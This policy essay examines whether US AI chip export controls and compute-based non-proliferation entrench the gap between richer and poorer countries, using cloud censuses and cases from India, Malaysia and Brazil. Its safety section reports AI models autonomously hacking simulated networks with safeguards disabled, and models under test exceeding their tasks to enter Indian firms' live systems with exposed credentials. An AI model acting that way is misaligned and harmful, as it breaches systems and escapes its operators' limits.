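# Do AI chip controls and non-proliferation entrench the divide between the Global North and the Global South?

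## Who has AI compute and what the US rules restrict

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to foreign buyers. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of these chips, and the factories in Taiwan that make them depend on American technology, so the US government can require a licence even for a sale between two other countries. From October 2022 it used this power mainly against China. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have limited supply to most of the world, and the debate widened from national security to include development. Critics in India and elsewhere say that such limits, and the wider idea of keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities in few hands, keep poorer countries dependent. Defenders reply that the limits reduce risks every country shares and do poorer countries little harm, or that richer countries can compensate them for the harm.

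Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Training one of the largest models takes thousands of these chips working together for months. Running a trained model (inference) is less demanding, and older chips can often do it. Because chips differ so much in performance, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023.

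The phrase "AI divide" covers gaps between countries in hosting compute, building models and using AI. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* similarly distinguishes access to AI from the capacity to produce it. A country can be further behind in one than in another. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that Kenyan start-ups short of local compute work at night, when renting chips overseas costs less. They build and use AI even though Kenya hosts almost none of the hardware. "Global North" and "Global South" are loose names for richer and poorer countries, and neither matches any group in the US export rules.

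Some safety researchers want limits on more than chips. AI non-proliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy, means limiting how many actors obtain dangerous AI capabilities by restricting chips, models or both. Chip controls are also a form of compute governance, which means steering AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting compute. Other forms, such as tracking chips or giving them to universities, need not deny chips to anyone. Open-weight models complicate all these policies because their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. No government can recall the copies, although running them still takes chips.

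The controls entrench the divide if they make it wider, or harder to close, than it would have been without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so neither a scarcity of AI chips in Africa nor a shrinking gap settles the question. Africa might have had almost no chips anyway, and the gap might have shrunk faster. For the controls to have entrenched the divide, they must have kept chips from buyers who would otherwise have had them, and the shortage must have set back the hosting, building or use of AI more in poorer countries than in rich ones.

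### Where the chips are

Cloud companies treat the number of AI chips at each of their sites as a trade secret. The closest thing to a public map is *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), an Oxford-led census by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins based on what those companies offer their customers. In October 2023 the researchers went through the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent and listed every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres near a named city. Customers who rent AI chips have to choose a region, and the chips available vary by region. The researchers noted which regions offered the H100, which offered its 2020 predecessor, the A100, and which had only the V100 of 2017. They also interviewed ten experts about the reasons for the pattern.

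They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered AI chips, and China (27) and the United States (22) had nearly half of those. Of the nine regions with H100s, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. The "Compute North" has A100s or H100s, which suit training. It includes the United States, China and fifteen others, of which the researchers place only India in the Global South. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* notes that thirteen of the seventeen belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The "Compute South" has only V100s, which are adequate for running models but slow for training them. Its thirteen members include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and South Africa, as well as Switzerland and Taiwan, though Taiwan makes most of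 the world's AI chips. All other countries are in the "Compute Desert", with no AI chips in the public cloud.

The categories match national income only roughly. Belgium, Norway, Spain and the United Arab Emirates all fell in the Compute Desert. The paper also puts every low-income and lower-middle-income country there, but that can't be quite right, because India is lower-middle-income on the World Bank's scale and is in the Compute North. Still, the poorest countries had none of the compute it counted, and being in the Desert matters more for them than for Norway, which can afford to build or rent what it lacks.

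The census has limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. It covers only public cloud, the capacity that any customer can rent. It leaves out private clusters such as Meta's, government supercomputers, and Google's own AI chips, which may be a significant fraction of the world total. Finland is placed in the Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AI-capable chips. The census also counts regions, so one with a few dozen A100s scores the same as one with tens of thousands. The experts thought that counting actual chips would make the American lead look larger, which suggests that the census understates concentration.

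Export controls explain why China's cloud regions offered no H100s and relied mostly on V100s, which the United States did not control. They do not explain why older chips also predominated in the rest of the world. Lehdonvirta and colleagues offer two other explanations. New chips may reach Nvidia's home market first and spread later. Or the pattern may sustain itself, because the first big customers for training were American and cloud companies put their best chips near them. Developers elsewhere could send training jobs to the United States with little loss of performance, so there was little reason to build a second centre. But users notice the delay when inference runs on a distant server, which would explain why the weaker chips had spread more widely. The gap closes with time under the first explanation but may last under the second, with or without controls. The gap in hosting already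 existed fifteen months before the United States proposed to cap supply worldwide.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) reports a later round of the census, which added three European companies and so covered nine providers with about 70 percent of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions in this round had AI chips. The Decoder puts the number of host countries at 32, ITPro at 33. The European Union had 27 of the 132 regions (about 20 percent), the United States 26 (20 percent) and China 22 (17 percent). Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. In 2023 Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one region with V100s. Either the cloud companies have since retired those chips or the researchers stopped counting them, so the two rounds do not show a clear trend.

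Ownership is more concentrated than location. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* uses a different dataset, of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, and estimates that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. A country can therefore gain a data centre without gaining much control over it. For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues ask whether a country's compute is on its territory, who owns the data centres, and who supplied the chips.

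### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

Until 2025, the US rules aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of particular places, first China and then, from October 2023, a wider set of countries of concern. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, addressed large numbers of chips going to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, said the rule was meant to ensure that the largest clusters of chips, which can train the most advanced models, were built only where the risk of misuse or diversion (the transfer of exported chips to a buyer or country barred from having them) was low.

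Every limit in the rule uses a unit called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Multiplying operations per second by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it does less precise arithmetic faster. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It performs half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. For a shipment, the exporter adds up the TPP of all the chips.

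Under the rule, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more would need a US licence for export to any country, as would some weaker chips with high performance for their size. Exceptions and quotas then divided countries into three tiers.

The top tier was the United States and eighteen others. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based in the top tier could generally keep buying chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The strict existing rules stayed in place for the bottom tier, which was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The remaining countries, roughly 150, were in the middle tier.

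The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two criteria for the top tier. The government had to have taken measures to prevent diversion, and local firms had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies. Neither wealth nor a formal alliance guaranteed a place. Switzerland and Singapore, both richer than most top-tier countries, landed in the middle tier with India. So did Israel and Poland, even though Poland is a NATO member. The result still favored rich countries, because no poor country reached the top tier.

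Each middle-tier country had the same default allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. The bureau would presume approval of licence applications until the chips licensed to a country reached that total, and would then refuse further applications. India, with 1.4 billion people, therefore had the same default allocation as Malta, with half a million. A government that gave the US government suitable security assurances could have its country's allocation raised by up to 100 percent.

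| Limit under the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| Country allocation after security assurances | up to 1,580 million | about 100,000 |
| One authorised company in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| One authorised company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 |

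As the table suggests, a country could host more chips than its national allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that a company could apply for its own authorisation, after which its chips no longer counted against the allocation. A "national" authorisation, one of two kinds, was open to companies from anywhere outside the embargoed group, including India and Brazil. It let each company build up to a limit that rose every quarter until 2027. The bureau set that limit about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several such companies could operate in one country. Each had to complete an intensive application and meet strict security requirements, including a demanding US government standard for cloud computing.

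The "universal" authorisation let companies based in the top tier build data centres almost anywhere with a single approval, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI compute inside the top tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. The 7 percent cap would also have prevented a middle-tier country from hosting a very large share of Microsoft's or Google's capacity, however secure the site.

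Any buyer outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, though a certification and notice to the bureau were required. A university or start-up would rarely have needed more. These orders did not count towards the country allocation, which covered only licensed chips.

The rule also restricted exports of AI models for the first time. Exporting the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) required a licence if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would by default refuse licences for buyers outside the top tier. This included closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with US technology. Companies from the top tier could still store such weights in a middle-tier country if they met security conditions. An American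 developer could therefore have run its best model from a data centre in São Paulo, while a Brazilian company would have been unlikely to obtain a copy. Customers anywhere could still use the model over the internet, because the bureau put no new restriction on that access.

The bureau exempted open-weight models. It knew of none above the threshold at the time, and it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks "for now". It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, reasoning that no one would try to steal it.

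Almost none of this was ever applied. The rule took formal effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and partner governments, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The government did not formally remove most of it until 19 November 2026, and the notice of removal states that the rule "has never been enforced". Any harm from the caps must therefore have come from companies and governments changing their plans in expectation of them.

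### The November 2026 rule

The removal was part of a new regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect the same day. Following an executive order, its text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "AI". The regulation removed the country allocations and the control on model weights. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it kept two parts of the old framework: an exception for companies that develop, make or store chips, and the provision that gives the United States worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with its technology.

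The rule replaces the worldwide licence requirement with a shorter list of countries. Exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there. India is not among the five. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries that Washington already regarded as security concerns. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the White House. The bureau warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system.

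The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply when the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one for the same chips. Under the three-gap definition, the rule leaves hosting fairly open and mainly restricts local ownership, where the Oxford figures show the greatest concentration.

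The other main change closes a route that Chinese companies had used lawfully. The bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent one in Malaysia or Thailand. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The bureau decides these applications case by case. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites. An operator that takes on such a customer after buying its chips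 also needs a licence. Operators already serving such a customer above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

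## Whether the chip rules held developing countries back

The charge that US chip rules hold poorer countries back rests on four premises:

1. Capable AI needs a lot of compute.
2. The rules cut a country's supply below what it would otherwise buy.
3. The country has no good substitute.
4. The loss lasts, so the country does not simply catch up a year or two later.

Hardly anyone disputes that training the largest models takes enormous amounts of compute. The other premises need testing, and the evidence on them is limited. The United States never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so estimates of how it would have affected supply have to compare its caps with what countries planned to buy. The November 2026 rule has been in force only since 19 November.

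### What critics objected to

Critics of the AI Diffusion Rule objected to its limits on how many chips countries could import, its ranking of countries into tiers, and the uncertainty and dependence they said it would create. Addressing one of these complaints often doesn't address the others.

One complaint was that the caps on chip numbers were too low. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry body, expected little trouble before 2027. He worried that Indian companies might later have to delay or shrink data centres needing hundreds of thousands of chips while global competitors went ahead.

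Sahu and Rao (2025), analysts at the Indian policy institute Takshashila Institution, were more concerned with uncertainty. In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, they pointed out that the rule set no limits for the years after 2027, which made long-term purchases hard to plan. Licences under the country allocation would go to whoever applied first. Indian companies could also apply for their own authorisations, but the analysts thought approval implausible without assurances between the US and Indian governments, so a company that met every published condition could still have had to wait for those assurances.

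A country's tier mattered even where chips were plentiful. India was the only member of the Quad, its partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia, outside the top tier. When the Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned the rule in May 2025, one reason it gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status".

Critics in India and the United States made nearly opposite predictions about dependence on American technology. Sahu and Rao expected Indian companies that built data centres under the rule to become so tied to American hardware and software that a later switch to a supplier such as China's Huawei would be costly and impractical. The conditions for authorisation also encouraged this dependence, because they required a supply chain independent of China. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, an American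 think tank, warned that the caps would drive countries towards non-American suppliers and so weaken the US lead. Both predictions could have been right, but only about different buyers. The outcome would have depended largely on whether non-American suppliers had anything to sell.

### The caps against India's plans

In January 2025 the Indian government aimed to deploy a modest 10,000 to 18,000 chips through its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. Even if all of them had been H100s, 18,000 chips would have used only 36 percent of India's allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, and security assurances could have doubled that allocation. Eleven Indian buyers could also have imported more than 18,000 chips in a single year without a licence, through small orders of 1,700 each.

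An Indian company with its own authorisation could have acquired far more chips. Sahu and Rao put its limits at 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. When they wrote, the largest publicly known AI cluster, xAI's Colossus, had 100,000 H100s.

Because the limits were in TPP, they allowed fewer chips of a newer type. Sahu and Rao put Nvidia's B200 at about 2.2 times the H100's TPP of 15,800, or roughly 34,800. The country allocation would therefore have covered

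790,000,000 ÷ 34,800 ≈ 22,700 B200s.

The analysts put the 2025 limit for a single authorised company at 43,500 B200s, in place of 100,000 H100s. This implies a ratio of about 2.3 H100s per B200, rather than the 2.2 they state. They warn that India would use up its quota faster by buying the best chips. It would get fewer chips, but the quota allows the same total performance either way. The more serious problem is that the country quota was fixed for three years while demand for compute keeps growing.

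Some private plans were far larger than the government's. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Reliance Industries, the Indian conglomerate, was planning a three-gigawatt data centre at Jamnagar. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so the site could power about two million of them, more than six times what one authorised company could have held in one country in 2027. Reliance might never have filled the site with AI chips, and certainly would not have done so by 2027, but a project on that scale would eventually have reached the cap.

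The rule was also less generous than its limits suggest, because a company had to qualify before it could use the larger ones. Sahu and Rao note that the required cloud-security standard, FedRAMP High, is routine for the American cloud giants but could strain smaller Indian operators. An Indian company that failed to qualify would have had to compete for a share of the 50,000 chips or stay within the small-order exemption of 1,700 a year. The caps would probably not have affected the government's programme, but they would have burdened Indian companies that needed more chips than the exemption allowed and could not yet pass an American security review.

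### Customers, power and other suppliers

A cap on chips does harm only if someone would have used the chips it blocked. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven*, published in October 2026, gives reason to doubt that India's own developers would have. Washington had in practice dropped the caps seventeen months earlier, and Indian users could get compute at subsidised rates. Even so, the research firm found the country's capacity "severely underutilized at home". It expects India's new data centres to serve mainly global cloud companies and their customers abroad.

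The low use of cheap chips counts against the claim that scarcity held India back. But India could still have lacked the very large, tightly connected clusters that training requires, and companies that have never had much compute may need years to learn how to use it. The finding suggests that more chips alone would not have given India many more models, though it doesn't prove that the caps would have done Indian developers no harm.

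India does not obviously lack capital either, at least for hosting. Investors committed more than $300 billion to Indian data centres in the year before the report, drawn partly by a 20-year tax holiday and by state concessions on land and power. Rhodium Group expects operating capacity to at least triple within three years. But it says that Indian attempts to develop frontier models from scratch have "run into walls". India's large IT industry is good at installing AI for businesses around the world, which takes different skills from training a frontier model.

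Electricity is a harder constraint to remove. India generates power cheaply, but surcharges, transmission fees and distribution losses make it expensive for industry. In the second quarter of 2026, the country wasted more than 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar power, 11 percent of its solar output, because the grid could not carry it. Data centres also run at night, so they need steadier and probably more expensive sources as well as solar. Land is difficult to acquire and a typical project needs 30 to 40 separate approvals, but none of these obstacles results from the US chip rules.

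But the boom also gives some support to the complaint about quantity, because it took place without caps. Had the caps stayed, American cloud companies would have faced the 7 percent limit in India, and Indian companies would have needed their own authorisations. The $300 billion consists of commitments rather than installed chips, and nobody can say how much of it the rule would have stopped. The rule could plausibly have slowed hosting considerably while making little difference to how many models Indians built. It is unclear how much India would have lost from slower hosting. Rhodium Group expects local opposition to data centres to grow, because states granted incentives in return for jobs that the centres cannot provide.

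If the caps had tightened, renting chips overseas would have been the easiest substitute. The AI Diffusion Rule left Indian customers free to do this, and distance matters little for training. Renting overseas is workable for a start-up that wants to train a model, but not for a government that wants to keep sensitive data on its own soil or be sure that no foreign company can cut it off.

Chinese chips were a weaker alternative. Rhodium Group describes the United States as racing to supply other countries before China can offer a complete package at scale. It also describes Chinese developers as so short of compute that they would be keen to rent India's spare capacity, and a country that short of compute has few good chips to export. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also discouraged switching to Chinese chips, warning in May 2025 that companies using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked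 breaking US export rules. Sahu and Rao recommend exploring hardware based on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design that no company owns, but only for the long term. For large-scale training, then, the premise that countries lack a good substitute is fairly sound for those that want to own the hardware, but weak for those that only want to use it.

### Diversion and the response in Southeast Asia

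The November 2026 rule has a narrower purpose than the AI Diffusion Rule. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presents the rule as closing a way around existing restrictions. The licences for Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries are based on a related worry, that chips will be diverted to China.

In Southeast Asia, Washington can point to the case of Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore. The US blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates in November on suspicion of diverting Nvidia hardware to China, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, says Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand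 and Indonesia face the curbs because they served as transshipment networks.

Malaysia has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021 and has approved 117 projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply and said the rules would give investors "clear direction". He said he would ask Washington to clarify how licensing would work and what services data centres could still sell to third parties. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) also reports a call for guidance and support for companies, which again reflects uncertainty about the rules.

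Johari's ministry says it never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix, and it is working with customs to find out whether chips they imported went on to other countries, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). But in mid-November Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips illegally. On 1 December he told parliament that the government did not know who was importing the chips and that he had asked the United States for a list. This does little to refute Washington's case, because a government that cannot name the importers cannot rule out diversion. But if the United States were willing to share what it knows, that might be a less restrictive remedy than licensing every non-American buyer.

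Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to Malaysia's cooperation the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept a US condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. Malaysia had "no other choice", he said, if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. But he would not accept a condition that kept Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. His remarks were about chips made in Malaysia, while the November rule covers advanced chips going into data centres, so they leave open how far he would defend those data centres' Chinese customers. Singapore was less accommodating, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called US claims that it had excess capacity "misguided and wrong".

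Malaysia also complicates the claim that chip controls entrench the divide, because earlier US controls probably helped its data centres. Chinese companies rented chips there, which gave operators a reason to build. The November rule takes away some of that business, but part of what Malaysian operators are losing existed only because of the earlier controls. India may lose a similar opportunity. In October, Rhodium Group foresaw Chinese demand for India's spare capacity, but that demand depended on a gap in the controls that Washington closed three weeks later.

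### Brazil

Washington has made a much weaker public case against Brazil. In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026), the Brazilian journalist Queiroz found that the rule names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of diversion in the country, and called Brazil's inclusion a preventive decision. In *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), The Brazilian Report suspects that the reason is a data centre project under construction at the port of Pecém for TikTok, which was founded by the Chinese company ByteDance. That would fit the stated worry about Chinese use of foreign data centres, but Washington has not confirmed that this was the reason.

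The rule could affect a public project designed to make Brazil less dependent on foreign computing. The science ministry plans to spend about one billion reais on a supercomputer, run by the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, that may need thousands of advanced chips. Queiroz points out that the rule does not distinguish between public and private buyers, so the government could still need American permission after it had secured the money and chosen a supplier. Brazil would have depended on American chip designers in any case, but the American government can now also hold up the order.

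Small buyers may even be worse off than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted small orders. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removed several licence exceptions, and does not list the one for small orders among the parts that survived. A Brazilian laboratory ordering a few hundred H100s may therefore need a licence it would not have needed under the Diffusion Rule.

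Brazilian data-centre companies face a different disadvantage. The new rule exempts American-owned buyers from the licence if they file monthly reports on the equipment, so American companies can equip data centres in Brazil more easily than Brazilian companies can. A federal scheme called Redata offers incentives to companies that build data centres in the country. Brazil would therefore be helping to pay for American companies' data centres, and it might end up hosting more compute but owning a smaller share of it.

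American companies may not rush to use the advantage. According to *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil* (Galão, 2026), Trump has threatened to tax those that build data centres abroad, which could deter projects planned for Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. If he imposed the tax while the bureau was slow to license Brazilian buyers, Brazil would struggle to get chips either through American data centres or by buying them itself.

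The timing has fed suspicion that the licences are meant to do more than prevent diversion. Brazil has asked the World Trade Organization to examine US tariffs, and Trump says he has told the Philippines to stop buying Brazilian food. Analysts cited by Galão link the risk of further restrictions to Trump's displeasure with Brazil's regulation of large technology companies and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's criticism of US policy. A government might therefore fear that the chip licences could become a bargaining tool, though none of this proves that they are one. Lula's government has so far responded cautiously, saying it is assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

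Whether any of these losses last will depend on how the bureau handles applications, and it has no track record yet. If it approves most of them within weeks, Brazilian and Malaysian companies will face little more than extra paperwork. If approvals take many months, American-owned data centres can first sign up customers and claim grid connections, which companies licensed later cannot easily take from them. The bureau is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

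## The safety case for restricting compute, and who pays for it

Defenders of compute limits can accept that some countries lose access to chips and still argue that the limits are worthwhile. In their view, some AI capabilities threaten people in every country, being first to develop those capabilities takes enormous amounts of compute, and governments can track chips and withhold them. They also argue that poorer countries lose little access or can be compensated for the loss. Critics in the Global South mostly dispute this last claim, but the others matter too, because a country has no reason to give up access to chips for protection that doesn't work.

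### Evidence of a shared danger

The clearest recent evidence comes from hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a simulated company network that is the hardest the institute has built and has no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

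Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result does not show that the public version could break into a real company. Still, any criminal can afford $50, and companies in Mumbai run much the same software as companies in London.

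India's government cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has already recorded two kinds of break-in involving AI, in an *Advisories* entry of 15 October 2026. AI developers told the agency that models they were testing had gone beyond their tasks, used credentials left exposed in code and settings to get into the live systems of Indian organisations, and read confidential records. None of the organisations noticed. Separately, criminals used freely available AI hacking tools against Indian targets and cut the time between break-in and final damage from days to a few hours.

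These incidents show that the danger reaches India. They are weaker evidence for restricting chips, because the criminals' tools were already public and the weaknesses they exploited were, in the agency's word, "conventional". Better password security would probably have stopped more of these attacks than chip licensing.

Some safety researchers fear outcomes much worse than hacking. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that, unless governments change course, AI far more capable than humans will escape human control and probably cause human extinction. Many experts dispute that forecast, but extinction would also kill people in countries that had no chips.

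### Why chips

Tim Hwang drew attention to the role of compute in 2018, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for governing AI through it. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that people can copy and send. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make them easier to control:

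- They are detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- They are excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand them over.
- They are quantifiable, because regulators can measure and verify computing power.
- They come from a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies dominate design, manufacturing and the machines that print the finest circuits.

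A government can use these properties to keep a register of chips, require cloud companies to report large training runs, give chips to countries that lack them, or block sales. Sastry and colleagues discuss all of these options but disagree among themselves about which are desirable. They also warn that controls could concentrate power, encourage smuggling and push buyers towards separate supply chains, and they recommend exempting small-scale compute. The four properties make it possible to exclude a buyer, but governments still have to decide whom to exclude. A worldwide limit that bound American companies would rely on the same properties as a ban on sales to one country.

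Chips are also harder to track in practice than in principle. Malaysia, for example, has had difficulty identifying its importers. Chip limits mainly affect who can build a dangerous model. Once the model exists, $50 of computing may be enough to misuse it, so developers also have to guard the weights and choose their customers carefully.

### Keeping a lead or limiting everyone

People use "non-proliferation" for two different policies. One keeps the United States and its allies ahead by denying chips to others. The other stops everyone, including American companies, from building the most dangerous systems.

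Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, consider a version of each. In their "US National Project", Washington races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low, since few people would have the technology, but the risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control over AI as high. In their "Halt", countries first build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous development, then suspend frontier work until they can resume it safely. They rate the risk of authoritarian rule or some other bad permanent outcome as medium, and the other three risks as low. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt, though they concede that a halt would be difficult to arrange and would slow the benefits of AI.

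A policy of keeping a lead is meant to preserve the gap in building models, at least against rivals, though poorer countries might still use American models and host American data centres. Under a universal limit, the leaders would stop and everyone else could catch up to the ceiling, so the gap in building should narrow. But the limit wouldn't move any chips to poorer countries, and the gap in hosting could stay as wide as before. Poor countries, like rich ones, would also wait longer for any advances in medicine or farming that more advanced AI might have brought.

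The AI Diffusion Rule was a policy for keeping the United States ahead in AI, with security conditions attached. Its standards for foreign data centres would have made model weights harder to steal, which helps everyone. But it did not limit training in the United States, while it held even authorised companies in middle-tier countries about a year behind the expected frontier. The safety argument for a lead is that the country in front has room to slow down and be careful, but the rule did not require the United States to do so.

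*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes another way to limit development, in which rival powers threaten to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher think a similar arrangement would need little cooperation but carry a high risk of war. Countries that couldn't carry out sabotage would have no say over the limit and no way to challenge it.

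### Objections to limiting compute

Critics ask why countries that do not build the riskiest systems should face the restrictions. CERT-In did not name the developers whose models entered Indian networks, but The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported similar behaviour by their models. Capping India's own chips would not protect Indian networks from a test that goes wrong in a foreign laboratory.

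Defenders can reply that governments find it easier to supervise five frontier developers than fifty, and that a harmless buyer today may be a reckless developer in three years. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the number small, but it doesn't justify leaving the existing developers unrestricted. The objection is therefore much stronger against the policy of keeping a lead than against universal limits.

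In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that compute is the wrong thing to measure. The "mirage" is the belief that a model's danger depends mainly on how much compute was used to train it. They cite Ukraine's military, which uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. They also point out that Chinese companies trained leading models such as DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with US export rules.

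These examples show that chip limits miss some dangers, but not that they miss all of them. A small model that recognises targets for a drone cannot plan a break-in to a well-defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do that either, but its successors could, so the most advanced models matter for some dangers.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that safety through scarcity means "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the Global South, because it forces countries there to rent software and computing from the North. They support the phrase with a citation but no data of their own, and it doesn't fit well with India's underused chips. Their argument about surveillance is more persuasive. Governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America import AI systems for policing and identity checks that need too little compute to be covered by chip thresholds. People there may have more to fear from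 these systems than from a frontier model.

Gupta and Reddie's history of US policy also raises doubts about whether Washington applies its security reasoning consistently. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of H200-class chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Eleven months later it required licences for Brazil because chips there might end up in China. Gupta and Reddie blame such reversals on the lack of an agreed definition of the harm the controls are meant to prevent.

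Better algorithms are a more serious problem for compute limits, since they affect universal limits as well. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400 percent a year. If developers therefore need a fifth as much compute each year for the same result, a capability that first took C₀ operations will take, after t years,

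C(t) = C₀ ÷ 5ᵗ.

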